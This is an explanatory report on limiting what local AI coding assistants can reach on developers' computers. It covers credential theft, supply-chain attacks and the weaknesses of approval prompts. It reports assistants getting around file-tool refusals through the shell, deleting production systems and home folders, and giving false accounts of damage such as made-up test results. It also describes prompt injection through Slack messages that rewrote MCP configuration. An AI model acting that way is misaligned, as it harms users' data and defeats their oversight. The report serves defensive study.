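# Limiting what local AI assistants can reach on developers' computers

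## What can a local AI assistant reach on a computer?

A local AI assistant combines a language model with tools that run on the user's own computer. The best-known ones, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, help with programming. They read a project's source code, change it, run its tests and try again when the tests fail. To do this they start programs on the developer's machine, and those programs normally run with the developer's own permissions. The assistant can therefore reach far more than the project, including private documents and saved credentials (keys, tokens, passwords and login sessions that prove identity to another system). It can use those credentials to reach production systems, the live systems that serve a company's users. Permission scoping means limiting this reach by setting which files, network addresses, tools and credentials an assistant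 may use, how it may use them and for how long.

### From a request to a running program

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts an assistant and asks it to fix a failing test. The project folder is the workspace, where the assistant should do its work. The developer's message goes first to the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness then assembles a prompt from the developer's sentence, standing instructions, a note on the current folder, and a list of tools the model may request. One of those tools starts new processes on the local machine. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness executes any tool call, appends the output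 to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a closing message.

The model can act on the computer only by producing a request that another program executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own".

The harness has more control over some kinds of tools than others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes built-in tools, such as a file reader, from the shell tool. The harness implements the file reader, so it can check every path before opening it. A shell command is text that the operating system runs, and it can start any program that the user could start. That program may start others. The harness receives whatever these programs print, which may not include what they did.

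The loop also has the side effect of sending the model's server the contents of any file the model requests. In Bolin's worked example, the model requests a project's README file, and the next message to the server includes the file's text. If the file had been a private key, the key would have left the machine the same way, without any attacker involved.

### What the program inherits

An operating system attaches an identity to every running program. On Windows, a "process token" records whose program it is and what privileges it has, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Linux and macOS use a numeric user ID for much the same purpose. A new program normally gets the identity of the program that started it. If a developer starts a terminal, the terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell and the shell starts the test runner, all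 four programs run under the developer's identity.

Private keys in the home folder are usually set so that only their owner can read them, a protection many developers rely on. This keeps out other people with accounts on the same machine, but not the assistant, because its commands run as the owner. The assistant still can't open files that the developer can't, such as those in other users' private folders and system files that need administrator rights.

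Each program also passes its environment variables, which are named pieces of text, to the programs it starts. Developers often keep database passwords and service keys in these variables for their own software to use. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the result as a class of failure in which the assistant, the programs it starts and any other code on the machine can read credentials that work from anywhere once copied.

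A local assistant can also use the developer's network access. An ordinary desktop system lets a user's programs connect to almost any address, including company servers that only the developer's machine can reach. With a saved credential, the assistant can reach systems well beyond the laptop. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Code ran an infrastructure tool's deletion command and removed the production systems of a company called DataTalks.Club.

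Products differ in how much of this inherited access they remove by default. Wiesen writes that Codex can read files almost anywhere, but its default mode confines writing to the workspace and blocks the internet. It does so with a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process and everything it starts. Plaskett (2026) reports in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* that the command-line version of Claude Code had its sandbox off by default in May 2026. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, reported in July 2026 that even with the sandbox on, the shell can by default still read the whole computer and receives the environment variables.

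### Where the model runs, and where its tools run

What an assistant can reach on a computer depends on the tools it has there, not on where its model runs. Codex normally pairs a cloud model with commands that run on the laptop, so it can change local files. Bolin notes that the developer can point the same harness at a different model server. If that server is the laptop itself, file contents no longer travel to an outside provider, but the commands can still reach everything they could before. A local model in a plain chat window, with no tools, can only produce text. If it writes a command that would delete a folder, nothing happens unless a person runs that command in a terminal.

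What an assistant can damage depends on where its tools run. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud runs in containers that OpenAI manages and has no access to the user's machine, while the command-line program and editor extension run locally. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code uses the same loop and tools everywhere, but lets users choose where the code executes. The choice may not be obvious on screen, since Anthropic's desktop app offers both Anthropic-hosted and local sessions. A single conversation can also run web searches on the provider's servers and shell commands on the laptop.

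A user of a cloud model also has to trust its host. Scott Logic points out that the host could add tool calls to the model's replies, and that an unprotected harness would run them. The host would have to be hacked or malicious, so the risk is remote for most users, but it would be serious if it happened.

### Who may do what to which object

Access control decisions depend on who is acting, what they want to do, and which object they want to act on. For example, a file's access control list records which users may read, write to or execute it. An ordinary permission check does not consider purpose. If it lets a program read a developer's private key to log in to a server, it also lets a hostile script running as the same user read and copy that key.

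The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. For conventional software, somebody can work out that need in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Android app, which has a fixed set of functions. Its developer picks permissions from a list, and a reviewer can compare them with the code. An assistant has no fixed set of functions, and it receives its task in ordinary language, with no policy already written for that task.

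In their example, a user of GitLab, a site for hosting code and tracking work on it, tells the assistant to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The narrowest policy sufficient for this task would let the assistant open that issue and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires no writing. The system could discard the conversation and derive a new policy, which is secure but loses useful context. Or it could keep the conversation and derive the new policy from text that now includes whatever strangers wrote in the issue.

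It is even harder to predict which files an assistant will need to fix a failing test, because that depends on why the test fails, which the assistant has yet to find out. Legitimate work can also require access outside the workspace. Zhong and colleagues give the examples of programs that read the user's configuration and package managers that write to shared folders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes building controls that guarantee least-privilege access as an open problem for AI agents. In one of its cases, a testing tool in the coding agent Devin needed to open only a particular network port but could open any port to outsiders, including one that exposed the entire file system.

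Writing an exact policy is still an open problem, but a rough one is much easier to write. For example, a policy can forbid the assistant from reading the developer's private keys without anyone having to interpret the developer's request. Most test fixes don't need those keys, though a project that downloads its own components over SSH is an exception.

Any such rule must also be enforced somewhere the assistant cannot bypass it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the operating system's kernel, and tool calls to requests that the kernel must check. The comparison fails in an important respect, because a kernel has privileges that users lack, whereas in all four assistants the paper examined, the file checks ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Those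 four were general-purpose assistants of the OpenClaw type, so the finding may not apply to coding assistants, which are less extensible.

### Four ways harm arises

**A model's mistake** can cause harm without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of assistants misusing files and found that the model took a wrong action in 130 of them. In one, the assistant tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell interprets a bare tilde as the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project.

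**Prompt injection** is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a blanket ban on following text from these sources would severely limit the assistant, because tool documentation and linked issues are supposed to influence what it does. Harmful cases differ from legitimate ones in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current systems have trouble establishing the text's origin.

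**A malicious tool** is a program that the user installed for the assistant. Many such tools are MCP servers, which give an assistant tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *aiAuthZ* (2026) cites postmark-mcp, a package that went through 15 clean releases before its publisher added code that stole email, so an inspection at installation would have found nothing. The harness's sandbox may not help. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

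**A poisoned project or dependency** brings hostile code onto the developer's computer. A dependency is other people's code that a project uses, and it can run during a build. A project's configuration files can also contain commands. Plaskett describes a flaw in older versions of Claude Code that let a program hidden in a downloaded project run before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Vendors treat that as a defect and fix it. If the user has accepted the folder, vendors generally hold the user responsible for what its configuration runs.

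Which of the four deserves most attention depends on which incidents are counted. Wang and colleagues assigned a root cause to each of 199 incidents with AI agents of all kinds. Injected instructions were the most common cause, with 82 incidents, while malicious or altered components (tools and packages together) accounted for 21. But most of the injection cases were researchers' demonstrations. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Language models did the labelling, and a second, blind round agreed on the root cause in 55 of the 72. The real share of attacks is probably higher than in these figures, because a copied key is less likely to be noticed and reported than a deleted database.

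Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran five current models on them. Depending on the model, injected instructions led to harm in 0% to 28% of sessions, and malicious components in 49% to 73%. A plausible reason is that a model can be trained to resist strange instructions, while a malicious component may cause harm even when the model is only doing ordinary work.

### A routine build

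A developer asks for a failing test to be fixed. The assistant reads the test, edits a function and runs the project's usual build command. One of the project's dependencies is malicious, and during the build its script tries to do three things:

- read the developer's SSH key, a private file that proves identity to servers and code-hosting sites;
- change the shell's startup file, which holds commands that run whenever a terminal opens;
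- send data to an outside address.

The first two actions come from an example by Zhong and colleagues, and the third sends the key to the attacker over the network. On a machine with no sandbox, all three normally succeed because the script runs as the developer, who may read their own keys, edit their own startup files and open network connections. The stolen key works until someone revokes it, and the altered startup file runs the attacker's code again after the assistant has closed.

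The model made no mistake here and followed no injected text. Instructing it never to read private keys would not have helped, because it did not request the read. An approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action, would have shown a familiar build command. The dependency would do the same damage if the developer ran the build by hand, but an assistant may run many builds in an afternoon with nobody watching.

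There are four places to limit access along this path:

- **The harness** can refuse a tool call, or hold it for approval, before anything runs.
- **The operating system** can run a command with fewer rights than the user has, and apply the same limits to every program that the command starts.
- **The folder grant** settles which of the computer's folders the assistant gets at all.
- **The credential** can open fewer systems, expire sooner or stay off the machine altogether.

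## Why do attackers want developers' machines?

A developer's computer holds keys to many other systems, so an attacker who gets into it can often reach those systems too. In May 2026, one programmer's stolen token led to a malicious release of Nx Console, an extension that adds features to code editors. In October, attackers moved from engineers' computers into the production systems of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and took $6.3 billion. Many such attacks involve AI coding tools, though more often as bait or a source of valuable keys than as the program that carries out the theft.

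### What accumulates on the machine

Developers' tools save credentials so that people don't have to log in for every action. GitHub, a site where companies keep and release their code, has a command-line program called `gh` that works this way. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, explains that after a developer logs in, `gh` writes a token to a file in the home folder. Any program running as that developer can read the file or get the token from `gh`. The token represents a completed login, so a thief who copies it usually doesn't need the password or the code from the developer's phone.

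Hsu's article is the account of the May attack from Nx, the company behind Nx Console. Its list of the credentials that the malicious release searched for covers most of the table below, which adds source code and keys for AI services.

| What the machine holds | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source code | Look for flaws in the product, and for passwords that someone left in the text |
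| SSH private keys | Log in to servers and code-hosting sites as the developer |
| GitHub tokens | Read and change the developer's projects, and sometimes start a release |
| npm tokens | Publish new versions of the developer's packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code |
| Cloud profiles (Amazon, Google) | Read data and start or delete servers, within the developer's rights |
| `.env` files, where projects keep their settings | Open the databases and outside services that the project uses |
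| An open password-manager session | Read the passwords stored there |
| Keys for AI services | Run models at the owner's expense |

AI assistants add to the credentials stored on developers' machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* reports that those kept by Cursor can include keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The security firm LayerX found that an extension disguised as something harmless, such as a colour theme, could read these credentials and send them elsewhere without any further action by the user.

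An assistant's settings can also be worth stealing, because they show which services it connects to and may contain the keys for them. Daily Security Review's *Nx Console VS Code Extension Poisoned to Steal 1Password, AWS Keys* (2026) lists Claude Code configuration as a target of the Nx Console malware. Hsu's list doesn't include it, so this detail comes only from the press report.

### What a stolen key is worth

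Attackers can sell stolen credentials that they have no use for themselves. A Google report of 8 September 2026 describes a criminal group, UNC6780, that hides malware in open-source packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), the group collects credentials for AI tools from its victims and sells them to other criminals. Google's researchers say such attacks have become more attractive because there are now many more open-source components made for AI systems, including MCP servers, and because developers who work faster with assistants probably check other people's packages less carefully. The second reason is the researchers' judgement, and they don't offer a measurement to support it.

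Work by Wiz, a cloud security company, shows what buyers do with stolen keys. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes how Wiz tracked two companies' keys after they were stolen. The keys came from hosting platforms, not laptops, but a copied key works the same way wherever it came from. In both cases, somebody tested the key with a single query within 30 minutes of the theft.

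One of the keys was then used for between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day, it was used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, the Amazon service that rents out AI models, and roughly 90% of them succeeded. The other company's key appeared after seven days in what looked like a resale group. A single address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful. At list prices, the two companies' bills would have totaled over $100,000.

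Both owners had several days in which revoking the key would have prevented nearly all of this cost. But the early signs were easy to miss, because a few dozen extra calls a day look much like normal use. A key that expired after an hour would have been worthless to the resellers even if nobody noticed the theft.

### From one token to a software release

Some credentials are worth far more than a large bill, because they let a thief put code on other people's machines. The Nx Console attack shows each step of this route, and Hsu gives the times:

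1. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a collection of libraries for building websites.
2. Little more than an hour later, a contributor to Nx ran a routine install command in an unrelated project. The command fetched one of the malicious packages, whose script collected the credentials on the machine.
3. The malware was using the contributor's GitHub token within 74 seconds of starting. The attacker tried to extract more secrets from Nx's projects and deleted records of automated jobs.
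4. On 18 May, the attacker published version 18.95.0 of Nx Console under the contributor's name. It went to Microsoft's extension marketplace and to Open VSX, an independent marketplace that serves Cursor and similar editors.
5. Editors with automatic updates could install the new version without asking. It then searched those developers' machines for credentials, which could have started the same sequence again elsewhere.

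The attacker's tools changed on 15 May. Hsu suggests that the thief may have sold the token or that a second person had joined in. A planned switch by the same attacker would also explain the change.

Several safeguards could have stopped this, and Nx or its contributor had already partly adopted some of them. The project where the contributor ran the install command had a rule against packages less than seven days old. The malicious package was 77 minutes old, but the project's version of its package manager didn't support the rule and ignored it without a warning. Nx's practice was to keep `gh` tokens in a password manager that would release them only when needed, but nobody checked whether contributors followed it, and this contributor didn't. Nx also required a second person to approve each release of its other products, but not releases of Nx Console.

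Hsu writes that removing any one link would have broken the chain. That seems right for the approval rule and the age limit. The password manager is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because the malware in Nx Console also collected the contents of any open 1Password session. Keeping credentials off the machine avoids this problem.

Checking the package's origin would not have helped, because the attackers had taken over TanStack's release process and the malicious packages carried valid proof that they came from TanStack. UNC6780 uses a similar method. Its Dustmaker malware takes tokens from the memory of build servers and uses them to publish packages with valid signatures, according to Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*. Those packages can pass the automated trust checks that coding assistants rely on.

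### How far the Nx Console release spread

The malicious version of the extension was available for about 17 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and about 36 minutes on Open VSX. Reports often give the exposure as 11 minutes, but that is how long Nx took to react. Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers after every upload. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release read that email at 12:36 UTC and removed the extension 11 minutes later. Open VSX sends no such email. StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, had said in an early analysis that Open VSX was unaffected.

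The number of victims is less clear. Microsoft counted 28 installations and Open VSX counted 41 downloads, but Nx's telemetry recorded about 6,000 starts of the malicious version. These figures measure different things, because one person can start an extension many times. Microsoft's count may also leave out automatic updates. Nx had not resolved the difference when it published its account. It told everyone who had automatic updates on during that period to assume they had been compromised.

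Users had little chance to notice the malware, because opening any workspace in the editor was enough to start it (The Hacker News, 2026). It sent what it found directly to the attackers' servers, through GitHub's API, and through the domain name system (DNS). Blocking unfamiliar addresses would have stopped data leaving only by the direct route, because developers need GitHub for ordinary work.

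### From an engineer's computer to production

The Binance theft followed a longer route. The company outlined it in an initial report published on 3 November 2026, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives the main steps.

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets wanted to install an AI coding tool and downloaded an altered copy of Homebrew, a program many Mac users rely on to install other software. The altered copy appeared in a search advertisement above the genuine one, according to a person familiar with the case cited in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials.

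That response dealt with the keys, but the attackers had also learned what the engineer did and who his colleagues were. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer. The interviews included a video meeting with the head of an invented company and ended with a programming assignment containing malware, which the employee downloaded to a work computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of two wallet engineers' machines. On one they found a permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container of their own, and a script inside it began the theft. They emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and were still taking other currencies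 nearly four hours after the first transfer. Binance has since frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

The attackers needed a machine whose owner could already start programs on the production servers. With that, they could take all of these steps without breaking into the servers from outside. An engineer may use such a permission only once a week, but anyone who controls the computer can use it at any time.

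AI's role in this case is uncertain. The AI coding tool in June served as bait, since the engineer was looking for one when he found the altered download. Neither press account explains how the internal AI tool helped the attackers reach the two other machines, so the theft may or may not be an example of attackers using an assistant. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the company is rebuilding its internal AI tools and their access controls, which suggests that it considers them part of the problem. The FBI blames a North Korean state group for the theft, and North Korea denies it.

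### A tampered copy of Claude Code

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users may have received one, according to Cursor's notice, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The copies carried the genuine extension's identifier, so they looked to users like an ordinary update. Anthropic's systems and release process were not involved.

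The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), it added the attacker's SSH key to those accepted for logging in to the machine, opened a connection through which the attacker could return, and set itself to run again whenever the computer restarted. It also sent the attacker the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. It didn't send their values, but the attacker can tell from the names alone which computers hold cloud keys and are worth returning to.

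Remote login failed on most machines, because turning it on requires administrator rights that the extension usually lacked. Errors in the malicious code also hindered it. The attacker's key would still have worked on a Mac whose owner had already enabled remote login. Removing the extension left the key and the startup files in place, so affected users had to clean the machine separately and replace the credentials on it.

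Cursor gave the cause about two weeks later, on 13 November. It had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Inc. Russia reports that attackers had entered Fireworks' development systems on 24 October, after a security failure at the cloud company that hosted those systems. The stolen key gave read-only access to one storage area.

That storage area contained records of coding-assistant sessions, mostly from 2025. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) says some of these records contained readable credentials. The attacker used them to enter several of Cursor's internal services, obtained another credential there, and used it to place the altered extension on the marketplace's servers.

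A read-only key therefore led, in a few steps, to code running on developers' computers. The records came from sessions in which users had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. The exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers, but even that small number was enough. Credentials can enter such records when a user pastes one into the conversation or when the assistant reads a file that contains one. A company that wants to limit what its assistants expose therefore has to consider how long providers keep session records and who else can read them.

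### Attacks through the assistant and attacks beside it

Sometimes the assistant itself runs the attacker's commands. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025) describes a flaw that the research group Aim Labs found in Cursor. If a user asked the assistant to summarise Slack messages, a stranger's message could cause the model to change the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers. Cursor started any new entry in that file automatically, even if the user then rejected the change. The attacker's command ran with the developer's permissions. Cursor fixed the flaw in July 2025.

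Channel Insider reports that the Dustmaker malware puts files in the project folders where Cursor, Claude Code and the editor VS Code keep their settings, and that these files direct the tools to run malicious setup commands. Developers often share these folders along with the source code, so a colleague who downloads the project can receive the commands on a computer that the malware itself never reached.

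Other malware runs on the same machine without using an assistant. Nx Console is one example. The altered Claude Code extension is another, because its malicious part started before the rest of the extension and didn't use the model. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports a similar case from 2025. A developer who used Cursor installed what appeared to be an extension for Solidity, a programming language for cryptocurrency contracts. The extension had no working features. It installed software that collects browser, email and wallet data, and the developer lost $500,000.

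Limits on the assistant do little against malicious editor extensions. The editor starts extensions itself, so a sandbox around the assistant's shell doesn't cover them. An extension can still read a token file that the sandbox hides from the assistant.

Whether these limits apply to a malicious package depends on who installs it. In Hsu's account, the contributor's own session ran the install command that leaked the GitHub token. If an assistant had run it in a sandbox that hid the token file and blocked access to `gh`'s memory, the package's script could not have obtained the token by either route.

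Protection against both kinds of attack has to apply to the whole machine or to the credentials on it. A package manager can refuse very new packages no matter who requests them, as long as someone checks that the rule works. A developer can run the editor and all its extensions in a virtual machine that contains no personal files or long-lived keys. If publishing a release or starting programs in production requires a second person's approval, malware on a laptop can't do either with only the keys stored there.

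The thefts in this section with confirmed losses ran alongside the assistant, except Binance's, which used an AI tool in a way that remains unclear. Researchers found the Slack attack on Cursor and reported no known victims. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that prompt injection rarely caused harm in real use, but limits on assistants still matter. Developers increasingly leave installing and building to their assistants, so more malicious packages are likely to start from an assistant's command. A sandbox can contain those packages if the developer has turned one on.

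## Why are approval prompts and command rules not enough?

The harness's rules and approval prompts rely on what can be known about a tool call before it runs, which for a shell command is often only its text. Shortcomings of the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. Asking the user is also unreliable. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands that appeared among routine ones. Claude Code now leaves most approvals to a second model, which stopped far more of those commands but can't observe what a program does once it starts.

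### Rules, prompts and trusted folders

Claude Code has three kinds of rules. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule makes the harness ask the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the call run without asking. Anthropic explains that the harness checks them in that order, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. If a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud, a developer can't allow just the one that lists stored files.

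The harness enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do, but the model can fail to follow an instruction in the conversation. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction from the user. In 28 of those, the instruction was no longer in the model's context because the harness had shortened a long conversation to make room.

Rules for the built-in file tools name paths, as in "never read `.env`". Rules for shell commands match patterns of text, so one rule can allow `npm test` followed by anything. When the model joins commands together, the harness checks each one separately, so permission to run `npm test` doesn't cover a second command joined to it.

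If no rule allows or blocks a command, the harness shows an approval prompt. The user can usually allow the command once, refuse it, or allow it and skip the prompt for similar commands. In Claude Code, the last choice saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project.

A command rule can permit much more than the user intended. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex requested approval for a long script that replaced one word in one file. The prompt included an option to let Codex run `sed -i`, which edits files in place, without asking again. A user who accepted this to get one edit done would also allow later edits to other files. OpenAI tells users to review the rules that Codex suggests before accepting them.

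A project's settings can include allow rules as well as commands, so coding assistants ask whether the developer trusts a newly opened folder. Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules until the developer trusts the folder, but applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict access. Codex loads a project's command rules only if the developer trusts the project, and OpenAI says that Codex may not have permission to write until then.

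Developers have to answer a trust prompt before they have read the project, often knowing little more than where it came from. Claude Code's prompt helps by listing the permissions that the folder would grant, but it doesn't appear in scripted runs, where nobody is present to answer it.

Earlier versions of Claude Code sometimes asked too late whether the user trusted a project. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic was told of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command from them before asking. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying these steps until the user accepts.

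Even a well-timed approval prompt can't protect a developer if a project they trusted later becomes malicious, for instance because the Dustmaker malware has infected a colleague's copy.

### How the products' defaults differ

Zhong and colleagues compared six assistants in early 2026: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI, the open-source OpenCode, and Copilot in Microsoft's editor VS Code. The table gives each product's policies on built-in file tools and the number of rules it supplied for shell commands.

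| Product | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Supplied shell rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 |
| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | 120 |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 |

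Parts of the first three rows no longer match the vendors' documentation or later tests. Claude Code's row describes what is now called Manual mode. Anthropic says recent versions start in auto mode, in which the assistant can edit most project files without asking. It can also read files elsewhere on the computer, though Claude Code asks the first time a file tool does so.

OpenAI now says Codex asks for approval before editing files outside the workspace, whereas the table lists it as refusing. The table lists no restriction for Cursor, but Plaskett found in May 2026 that its desktop application asked before accessing content outside the workspace. Some of these differences may arise because the table covers only built-in file tools, while OpenAI and Plaskett describe the products more broadly. Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Copilot may also have changed since early 2026.

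The number of shell rules is a poor measure of how well a product protects its user. Cursor came with no shell rules but had its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code came with about 150 and had its sandbox off by default.

### What the 290 reports contain

Zhong and colleagues presented their study at SOSP, an operating systems conference, in 2026. They collected reports dated February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub's issue pages, where users report software faults, provided 205 of them, while 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 assistants, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

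The researchers first read 100 of the 290 reports by hand to define a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions.

The collection contains 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). The researchers assessed harm only in the 207 incidents and exploits. The assistant overwrote or otherwise wrongly changed files in 44% of these, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Harm occurred outside the project in 42%, affecting system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets (13%).

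Among cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. In 23%, the user lost everything affected, such as personal documents with no backup, and in 17% they lost part of it, such as work not yet saved to the project's history. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo.

Users often could not rely on the assistant to tell them about the damage. In 68% of the reports that record its reaction, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong. It acknowledged the harm in 21%, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps.

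The researchers then looked for causes in all 290 reports. The counts overlap because one report can have several causes.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instruction not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguard failed (147), policy too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Approved everything automatically (80), prompt too uninformative to judge (31) |

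These numbers describe what people chose to report. Nobody counted the sessions that ended without trouble, so the study can't show how often harm occurs per hour of use. It can't rank the products either. Claude Code has more than twice as many reports as Cursor, but it may have had more users, or users who were more likely to complain on GitHub.

People's choices about which incidents to report also affect these shares. They are more likely to write about a lost home folder than about a file they restored in a minute, so permanent loss probably makes up less than 40% of all mishaps. Among users whose reports show whether they noticed the harm at once, 83% did. That figure is probably too high as well, since people can't report harm they never notice.

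The harness's large share of the causes calls for similar caution. The 83 weaknesses, which are flaws that haven't yet been shown to hurt anyone, raise its count because most such flaws are likely to be in the harness. The researchers were also building an alternative, a file system that records and controls an assistant's changes, so they had reason to look closely at what existing safeguards lacked. Still, the two failures they describe in most detail result from how the tools work and don't depend on the exact counts.

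### A rule on one tool leaves other routes open

If a developer forbids the assistant to read `.env`, the harness can enforce this on its built-in file reader, but the assistant can also open the file through the shell. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that a control on one of these paths doesn't automatically cover the other.

Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 reports. In some, the assistant read a file through the shell after the file tool had refused, and in others it wrote or deleted one. This can happen without an attacker, because a model trying to finish a task may treat a refusal like any other error and try something else. Anthropic has seen its models get around restrictions during ordinary work, and says that more capable models are better at finding ways to do so.

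Anthropic has since narrowed the gap. Claude Code now applies its file rules to common shell commands that read or change files, and to commands that write their output to a file. It also checks the target of a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), so a link inside the project doesn't give access to a forbidden file elsewhere.

A command can still read a protected file by searching the whole folder that contains it, and a script can open the file in its own code. In both cases, the file's name never appears in the command that the harness examines. Anthropic's documentation refers users to the operating-system sandbox if they need to block every program from a path.

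### The text of a command doesn't reveal its effects

Adding more rules for the shell has limited effect because a rule that matches text can miss the same action written another way. Files can be deleted with a deletion command, an option of a search tool, or a line in a program written in Python or another language, and a rule against one of these doesn't block the others. In an example from Anthropic, a rule against `git push` (the command that uploads changes to a project) fails to match the same command with an extra option before the word "push". Anthropic says that a deny rule on commands isn't a security boundary around the program.

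Conversely, one command can have very different effects. `python3 setup.py` is a common way to install a Python project, but it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. Anthropic warns about tools that set up a development environment and then run another program in it. A rule that allows such a tool with any arguments also allows a deletion command passed to it. Even with fixed arguments, the result can depend on the files present, the user's settings and the dependencies downloaded that day.

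Zhong and colleagues assigned 52 reports to this second failure, including some in which attackers used an approved command's options to write files or run their own code.

A stricter harness could require approval for every command it can't fully analyze. For example, Claude Code's Manual mode always requires approval for commands longer than 10,000 characters. But stricter rules interrupt users more often, and users may respond by turning the protection off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the assistant could remove duplicate files, and the assistant later deleted 90% of the project.

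Approval prompts don't solve the problem either, because they show the developer the same text that the rule checks. A developer asked to approve `python3 setup.py` would have to read the file, and possibly the code it loads, to know what they were approving. Few people will do that many times a day.

### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, and 97% according to the company's August post. Anthropic considers these figures a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

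On its own, the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully users review prompts. Most requests during programming are for harmless actions such as running tests, which a careful user would approve. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse only the dangerous prompts they catch. A user who catches all of them will approve 99.9% of prompts, while a user who catches only one in seven will approve about 99.99%.

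Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that they don't approve everything. But people also reject plans that are incomplete or not what they wanted, so the gap doesn't measure how well they look for danger.

A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of a normal approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It would have allowed 6 that testers refused.

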